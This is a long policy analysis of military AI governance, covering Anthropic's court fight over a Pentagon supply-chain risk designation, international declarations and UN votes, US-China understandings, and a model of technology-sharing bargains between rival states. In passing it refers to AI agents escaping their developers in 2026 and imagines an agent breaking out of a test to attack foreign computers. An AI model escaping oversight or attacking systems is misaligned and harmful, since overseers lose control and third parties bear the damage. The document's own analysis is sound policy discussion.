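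Lin wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its supplier, so her judgment did not require it to buy Claude. The judgment protects a company from punishment but does not give it a right to keep its limits in a government contract.

But Anthropic lost the Washington case. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to do certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company might have noble intentions,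 but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something subversive or deceptive, as the words around it in the statute do. She warned that the majority's reading would allow the government to designate any contractor that enforced in good faith a restriction the government disliked.

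The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but Lin also saw retaliation for public criticism where the D.C. Circuit saw a dispute over a contract term, partly because the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic publicly called for limits on AI.

The Pentagon can currently keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because in three major cases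 since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them, not an unelected software supplier, should decide how the country fights, within the law. Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's position was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department and "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports.

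Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also makes a practical argument, that commanders face uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are imprecise, and nobody wants to argue about them during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its two usage limits, but having to phone for an exception would still worry a commander.

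Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a Fox News report carried by WFMD that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, limits on these uses would barely have constrained it in practice, and it was fighting mainly over who sets them. A government with dozens of software suppliers could reasonably fear that each would forbid different uses.

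Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of how its models fail. He also said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Whether Claude can safely select targets is partly a technical question, and Anthropic has evidence about it that the customer lacks. A manufacturer has good reason not to sell a product for a use in which it believes the product will fail. The surveillance limit rests more on a political judgement that the law has fallen behind the technology. In a democracy, the usual remedy is for Congress to change the law, and a company that acts first substitutes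 its own judgement for the legislature's. But Congress may take years to act, and selling the tool in the meantime is also a choice by the company.

"Lawful" is also a less neutral standard than it sounds, because in secret work the government's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful. The people affected may never know there was anything to challenge.

### The terms other companies accepted

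OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The terms it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", but not to let a model independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It said it would run the models in the cloud, using its own safety software and staff with security clearance.

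The weapons term adds little to existing rules, because Directive 3000.09 does not always require a person to approve a strike. It could matter more if the Pentagon loosened the directive. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when they signed it, but outsiders cannot check this against the full text. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his company's place, and his company's own limits had also depended on the customer's word. OpenAI's staff and software might be able to observe more of how the military uses the models.

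The eight companies in the May 2026 agreements accepted "lawful operational use". Most of the detailed terms are secret, so some agreements may contain unannounced limits. The public information suggests that the companies mostly let the law and the Pentagon's own policies determine which uses are allowed.

### When the customer can switch

Within about six months of the ban, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. Michael told Vincent that staff using Maven preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found Grok much faster. He had an incentive to say this, but no public evidence shows that the change seriously harmed military work. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. When the department has several suppliers, each has less power to insist on conditions.

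As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of two uses, but it did not prevent the Pentagon from using another company's model for them if the Pentagon wanted to. The refusal may have had some influence on other companies, since OpenAI's published terms address the same two subjects, but those terms give the Pentagon more freedom. Anthropic had already agreed to offensive cyber operations, so its limits never covered the capability that worries governments most.

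A company's limits on how its model is used hold better when the model is hard to replace. The NSA reportedly accepted a ban on processing Americans' data with Mythos when it had few other models that could run on its older chips. A company can lose this leverage when a competitor releases a new model or the agency gets newer chips.

Refusal can also cost a supplier revenue, as every other supplier can now see. Anthropic told the California court that if the government's measures returned, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic has survived so far, with a reported valuation of over $900 billion, but a smaller company might not survive the same measures.

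The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make companies cautious about the safeguards they train into a model, as well as the contract terms they seek. If trained refusals count as manipulating the model, a developer whose model refuses more requests takes a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids. Seventeen former national-security officials made a similar argument in a brief asking the court to reconsider. They wrote that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". The brief is quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

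The Pentagon would find it harder to avoid a limit that every leading supplier shared, and harder still to avoid a statute, which would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers. Without a statute, if all of them refused a request, the Pentagon could retrain an open-weight model. It could also try to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened in February. He never carried out the threat, so it remains unclear whether that law could force a company to remove a model's safeguards.

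## What have governments agreed about military AI?

A law or a joint refusal by suppliers would restrain one country's armed forces. Restraining its rivals as well requires agreement between governments. Since 2023, governments have adopted declarations and UN resolutions on military AI and reached verbal understandings about it, but none of these is a treaty. Most concern how armed forces use AI. Those that also cover its development call for care but don't prohibit any kind of model.

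### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), attended by governments, companies, academics and campaigners. At the summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. For example, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and forces should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. More than 50 states eventually endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia did not. The endorsing states met in plenary and formed working groups. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, this process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025.

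The summit ended with a separate "Call to Action". RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) says more than 50 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* puts the number at about 60. A Reuters report says China did not endorse it, but the report seems to have confused this text with the one from the next summit, which China did reject.

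South Korea hosted that summit in Seoul in September 2024. Nearly 100 countries took part, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and just over 60, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding 20-point "Blueprint for Action". China declined, mainly because the blueprint included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" (quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 2024).

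Spain hosted the most recent summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). Some accounts, including Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, place it in 2025, perhaps because the organisers first planned it for late that year. Counts of the countries endorsing its declaration differ because states kept joining. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed on the day, and RSIS counted 40 by the end of the month. The ministry's later list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. It includes three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan), but not the United States, China, Russia, Israel or India.

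The Spanish text, "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026), is the most detailed of the summit documents. It covers military AI systems from early planning to retirement, and calls for legal reviews, records that investigators can follow after an accident, and tests that tie each system to defined uses. It also warns that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, and names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as possibilities. It invites states to share information about their policies, consider arrangements for talking in a crisis, and explore visits to each other's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". All of this is voluntary, and the condition on visits lets any government refuse one.

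A commission of experts set up by the Dutch government made five core recommendations. RSIS notes that the text leaves out three of them: a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

### Why the United States and China declined the Spanish text

The American refusal fits a wider change of policy. The Biden administration helped lead the earlier summits, but the Trump administration opposes international rule-making on AI. As evidence, Just Security cites the administration's National Defense Strategy, which dismisses the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and Hegseth's January memo. The United States had already said at the UN that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". REAIM is not a UN body and its text is not binding, but an administration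 that sees such texts as the start of a global regime would have little reason to sign one.

China's reasons are harder to establish. Its objection at Seoul cannot explain its refusal in Spain, because the Spanish text has no pledge on nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes China's call for rules based on "broad consensus", with the UN "playing its due role". This suggests Beijing prefers the UN to a forum that American allies created. Yet China endorsed the text from The Hague, which came from the same forum. It may have disliked the Spanish text's more specific requests for openness, or seen no advantage in signing when its main rival would not.

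Other governments hesitated too. The Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), says tension between the United States and Europe made some delegations wary of joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even when it trusts the other side to comply, so a declaration would not solve the problem. But most of the measures in the Spanish text would place little burden on an armed force, and better testing or training may make its systems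 more useful. States would have a much stronger incentive to cheat on an agreement to give up a capability, but nobody proposed one in A Coruña.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | What states decided |
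|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Arranged informal talks in Geneva in 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Urged further work on a draft, "with a view to future negotiations" |

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the votes mainly show what governments will support. The United States and Russia voted against all three resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* points out that the United States had backed a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. This time its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and over American forces, although the talks at issue were informal and would last only three days.

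No state with nuclear weapons supported the resolution on nuclear command. Six voted against it (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain, France and the United States had all promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so a vote against the resolution does not mean that a state wants to let a machine launch its missiles. The Spanish text omits a similar pledge, which RSIS attributes to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

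China also abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons, so its stated preference for the UN is less informative. Supporting the UN as the place to discuss rules does not commit China to any particular rule.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The longest-running negotiations are about autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 member states and restricts weapons thought to cause excessive suffering or to strike indiscriminately. In 2023, member states gave a group of government experts three years to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair.

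A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was then due to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting them, but the proposal failed. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, says activists accused Russia and the United States in particular of blocking stronger language.

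Early on 21 November, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said states had agreed only to talk about the issue for a 14th year. The new mandate goes further than the last one because states now have to draft an instrument, but the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

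Even a successful treaty would do little to limit frontier models. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a system that combines weapons with other technology and can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. A model that guides an armed drone could be part of such a system, but one that plans a cyberattack for an officer to approve would fall outside the description. The convention's precedent for an early ban, its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, is also limited because it forbids states to use or transfer the lasers but not to develop them.

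States that want a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate through the General Assembly, where one country cannot block a majority. Just Security expected loud calls for this if the review conference fell short of a full negotiating mandate. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia have shown little interest. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, doubts that agreements have much effect when the most powerful states openly sideline them. Hiebert thinks middle powers should write the rules anyway and keep them ready for when the major powers see their value. Such rules could still matter to the middle powers' own armed forces, some of which are buying frontier models, but would not show the middle powers what an American or Chinese laboratory was building.

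### What the United States and China have told each other

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had rejected the Seoul text two months earlier. The Lima statement was narrower, which may explain why China accepted it. The Seoul text covered "all actions" of certain kinds connected with using nuclear weapons, which could include a model's analysis of attack warnings. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, and neither government gave the other a way to check compliance.

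The next agreement came after Xi's summit with President Donald Trump in September 2026. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", which would next meet by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's statement of 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

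Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, had worked on the plan with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* says it is meant to let the two countries notify each other of AI-related threats. That would help if a criminal group used a model to attack banks in both countries, or if an agent escaped from its developer. The plan would not require either government to disclose a military project that was proceeding as intended.

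Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

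VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this understanding. The Chinese version is also vaguer. Rediff (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could equally mean military restraint or preventing accidents with civilian models. The leaders were willing to put another shared principle in writing. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

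The words "involved" and "major" in Bessent's statement are open to interpretation. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute is "involved", even though he has no time to examine each one. A cyberattack that cuts power to a city for an hour may or may not count as "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless states clearly define which decisions humans must make.

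Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. In September, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. These steps are consistent with the understanding Bessent described, because a state can keep a person in charge of each major operation and still build the strongest military AI it can.

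### Does any of this limit what a military may build?

| Instrument | Who joined | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the US but not China | No | Good practice in development and use |
| The Hague, 2023 | 50 to 60 states, including the US and China | No | General principles for development and use |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | No | Development and use, with human control of nuclear weapons |
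| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states, without the US or China | No | Development and use, in more detail |
| UN resolutions, 2025 | Large majorities, with the US against | No | Principles, mostly on use, and further talks |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 states | Undecided | Weapon systems, not models as such |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | US and China | No | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | US and China | No | Risks, benefits and incidents |
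| Shenzhen, 2026 | US and China, by Bessent's account | No, and unwritten | Use in major military operations |

None of these texts limits a model's abilities, caps the compute used to train it or requires a state to report that the model exists. A state that endorsed the Spanish text could train a model to break into foreign power grids and still do everything the text calls for, by having lawyers review the model, having engineers test it against a simulated grid and keep full records, and making a named officer responsible for each use. These steps would also make the weapon more dependable.

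Such testing and human checks could still prevent some accidents and mistaken attacks, but they do little about a harmful capability that works as intended.

### Groundwork or substitute?

Supporters of modest steps can argue that limits need preparation. An incident channel would let governments contact each other after escapes like those of summer 2026. If an American agent broke out of a test and attacked computers in China, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might not know whether anyone had ordered it. An early call could prevent retaliation, though a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident. Officials who had handled a few real incidents together would be better able to judge each other's explanations and would know whom to call.

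Shared testing practice could also support an agreement to forbid models that can break into well-defended networks, which would need a standard way of measuring that skill. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off. A government that left the safeguards on could disagree about whether the same model was legal. The unofficial talks that produced CNAS's 22 testing practices suggest that experts from rival countries can agree on some of these testing questions before their governments are ready to negotiate. Just Security likewise expects knowledge-sharing at REAIM to help states clarify and adopt norms. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, led exchanges in A Coruña on putting the principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026).

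Cold War history provides some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had pushed them towards both steps, so the hotline may not have made the treaty more likely. The Soviet arsenal also grew many times larger over the next two decades.

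Sceptics argue that talks let governments appear to act, by announcing a new mandate every few years, while they keep improving their weapons. Hiebert quotes Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warns that negotiations may become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". A hotline could even encourage risk-taking, if officials approve a more dangerous project because they expect to be able to explain an accident. Stafford and colleagues describe this kind of risk compensation in safety research, but nobody has shown that it happens with hotlines.

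The record since 2023 favours the sceptics on multilateral agreements. The Hague and Seoul texts each had more than 50 endorsers, but the more specific Spanish text has only 45, and the United States launched a declaration but later voted against talks. If these texts were leading towards limits, support should have held up better as the proposals became more concrete. The record between Washington and Beijing is more mixed. Their understandings have widened from the decision to use nuclear weapons to all major military operations, but the evidence for the broader one is an American official's statement in an interview.

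The channel announced in September is for incidents, so a government could build and deploy a dangerous model without ever having a reason to use the channel. Advance notice of large training runs for military AI would do more to prepare for a limit, because each state could compare the notices with what its own intelligence agencies observed. The United States and Russia have long exchanged similar notices before missile tests.

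## Would sharing technology persuade a rival to hold back?

No agreement between governments so far calls for a state to give up a military AI capability, and a state that gave one up would probably want something in return. In a technology-sharing bargain, the state that is behind gets some of the leader's advances in exchange for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models when both sides would keep such a bargain without anyone to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers illustrate an argument rather than describe real countries.

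### How the bargain works

Two states build up knowledge of AI in whole units, and one of them is ahead. Both want to be first to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the balance between them, but neither knows how much knowledge it takes. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state chooses whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states.
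3. If the discovery turns out to be the breakthrough, the race ends. The winner gains something in every later period, and the loser loses something.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead chooses how many units to give the other.

Accidents harm both states because a new system can do damage far from where someone first used it. Stafford and Trager mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly destroyed over a trillion dollars of wealth. They assume a state runs no such risk with technology it receives from the leader, because the leader has already tried it and can pass on what it learned.

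Knowledge also produces income in the meantime. In the paper's main example, each unit of knowledge yields 0.9 a period. If both states have it, they get 0.45 each, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all 0.9. Suppose the leader has five units and the laggard has three of the same units. The leader gets 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.15 a period, and the laggard gets 1.35. If the leader then discovers a sixth unit and shares nothing, its income rises to 4.05. If it makes the discovery but gives the laggard one older unit, its income rises only to 3.6 and the laggard's rises to 1.8. Sharing that unit leaves the leader with 0.45 less in every later period than if it had shared nothing.

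Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older unit of knowledge, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader ever fails to share or the laggard does research, the bargain ends for good and both states race. The leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is doing research.

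### Three gaps

*The IAEA Solution* states in its abstract that when the stakes are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In the paper's main example, each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

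| Gap | What the leader prefers | What the laggard prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | To share, because the laggard could easily overtake it | To race, because it has a good chance of winning | Race |
| Two units | To share | To accept | Bargain |
| Three units or more | To stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway | To accept | Race |

A laggard three units behind keeps researching, because ordinary discoveries are worth having even for a state that will never win. A period of research lowers its payoff by an expected 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from its own accidents. A discovery adds 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today if each period counts for 95% as much as the one before. A 40% chance of a discovery is worth about 3.4, so research is worthwhile however far behind the laggard is. For the leader, keeping one discovery to itself is also worth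 about 8.6, which is more than it would lose in a race against a rival with no hope of winning. It therefore keeps sharing only while it has some real fear of defeat.

Higher stakes therefore make a deal easier in this model, because they give the leader more to fear. If the loser of the race loses only 1 a period instead of 4, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between the two sides. The laggard would accept one however far behind it was, but the leader has too little to fear from losing to share its discoveries.

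Whether sharing works also depends on how much ordinary advances are worth. When they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out by itself. If they are worth a great deal, both sides want to cheat, and sharing fails whatever the gap between them. Between these extremes, a leader that badly wants to avoid the laggard's accidents may share even if the laggard has no hope of catching up.

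Knowledge has no countable units outside a model, so two governments could not measure exactly how many steps apart they are. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either would be easier to write into an agreement. But the two governments would still have to judge the gap for themselves, and a laggard that thinks it is about to catch up will refuse the deal, even if it is mistaken about the gap.

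### Why not simply pay the laggard?

A single payment gives the laggard no reason to stop its research, since it can take the money and carry on. Regular payments let the leader stop paying if the laggard cheats, but they often fail because the leader keeps its discoveries and the gap between the two grows.

Suppose the laggard would give up the race once it was five units behind. The leader could then stop paying, because there would be no race left to prevent. The laggard can foresee this when it is four units behind, and will start racing then, while it still has a chance. The leader knows this, so it stops paying at three units. The same reasoning applies at two and then at one, so the deal never starts. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind. It can always go back to racing, so the leader always has a reason to keep the deal.

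Stafford and Trager also found cases in which either sharing or payment works, and some in which only payment does. Sharing has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off.

A real government may break an agreement even when the other side can retaliate. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 under a new president and reimposed the sanctions. Iran kept to its limits at first, then gradually abandoned them. Iran had retained the ability to resume its work, as the laggard does in the model, but this did not keep the United States, the stronger party, in the deal.

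### When neither side can be sure

A laggard might promise to hold back in return for the leader's technology, then do research in secret. Stafford and Trager modelled this on the assumption that the leader cannot check at all. In their model, the laggard cannot openly use its secret discoveries, and an accident would reveal that it had cheated. For some parameter values, the laggard still gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. For others, the laggard does better by keeping its promise, because research costs money and it gets the leader's advances for free. The laggard is more likely to keep its promise if the breakthrough is far away, or if accidents are common or harmful.

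The leader could cheat too, by hiding its discoveries. To prevent this, the deal in the model requires the leader to hand over one unit of technology at fixed intervals. If the leader has a run of bad luck, the gap can close and leave it with nothing to hand over. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the deal may collapse even when the leader is honest. Even so, both sides sometimes prefer the risky deal to a race. These results are encouraging, but in each case only one side is unable to see what the other is doing, whereas two military programmes would probably both be secret.

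Stafford and Trager add that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would notice. This claim is plausible for training a frontier model from scratch, but much less plausible for retraining an existing one.

### The nuclear precedent

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the number of states with nuclear weapons could increase vastly within a decade. Today about 40 states have the means to build them, but only nine have them. One possible reason so few do is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a claim to assistance with civilian nuclear technology.

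The first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons much less than the final version did. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not already have it. Other states, including allies of both, objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Several of them mattered a great deal to the superpowers because US intelligence had estimated in 1958 that they could build a bomb within ten years. The objecting states insisted on something in return, and after the middle of 1967 the superpowers began to revise the text.

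In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, which must not hamper their economic development. Stafford and Trager think this history fits their own result. On their reading, the superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close. The case illustrates their result well, but they chose it knowing how it had turned out.

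Researchers disagree about how much the exchange itself achieved. The United States had promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which gave them less reason to build their own. Stafford and Trager accept that these guarantees mattered, but think help with civilian nuclear technology was also important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine. Ukraine also received security assurances, so the two effects are hard to separate. Many states may also have signed because they had never wanted a bomb, in which case the treaty did little to restrain them.

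The political scientist Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, rejects the idea that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a trade. He points out that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty, which weakened the incentive to sign. But Swango also records that states refused to join a discriminatory system without getting something in return. In 1974, India set off a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then made their help more firmly conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join the NPT.

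The same help can bring a state closer to a weapon. Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, found that states which received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. A civilian programme trains physicists and engineers, and some of its equipment can produce material for a bomb. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Both can be true because assistance makes a state more able to build a weapon, while the treaty gives it reasons not to. Help given without a firm promise not to build weapons may therefore be worse than no help.

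The NPT's supporters have also had to argue about what the promise of help covers. An essay in the Century Foundation's collection *Breaking the Nuclear Impasse* argues that the treaty was never meant to protect uneconomic plants for making nuclear fuel, which a state could quickly convert to make bombs. It gives the example of "peaceful nuclear explosives", which engineers once hoped to use for digging. These explosives proved so dangerous that the treaty refers only to their "potential benefits". A bargain over AI would need a similar list of things the leader does not have to share, and the parties would probably quarrel over it too.

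### When a civilian gift has military uses

Nuclear suppliers can separate at least some civilian goods, such as medical isotopes, from those useful in a warhead. Most advances in AI are harder to separate. A method that helps a civilian model reason through a long problem will help a military model do the same, and a laggard's army could retrain any model whose weights it received. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in trade, using a "guns-versus-butter" model in which countries divide their resources between arms and civilian goods. In such a setting, even a gift with no military use could leave the laggard with more money for arms.

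Sharing only harmless knowledge would be safer for the leader, but it would weaken the bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, the shared knowledge also brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough, which keeps its threat to race credible. If the leader shared only knowledge that was useless in a race, the gap between them would grow and the leader would have less and less reason to keep sharing, so the laggard could rely on the arrangement less.

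*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a leader could offer into development resources, access to finished systems and a share of the money. These differ in how much they help the rival's own research and whether the leader can take them back.

| What the leader offers | Does it help the laggard's own research? | Can the leader take it back? |
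|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Only by stopping further deliveries |
| Research methods or model weights | Yes | No |
| Remote access to a model | A little | Yes, immediately |
| Safety methods | Partly | No |
| Money | If the laggard spends it on research | Only by stopping further payments |

### Access without the weights

A leader could let the laggard's hospitals, firms and universities use its best model over the internet while keeping the weights in its own data centres. Users could not retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and the leader could record what they asked. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could make access to AI's benefits depend on following safety rules, which would give users something to lose if their government broke the rules.

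This answers much of the objection about military use, but Stafford and Trager class it as a form of compensation that transfers no knowledge. The laggard would still fall behind, as it would if it took money, and the leader might eventually switch off the service. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, and a government that remembered this would hesitate to run its hospitals on a rival's model.

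Remote access also allows distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a leader could lose a substantial part of its lead this way, even if no one steals its model's weights. Leaders want to prevent this, but distillation would help the laggard keep up, which would give the leader more reason to honour the deal.

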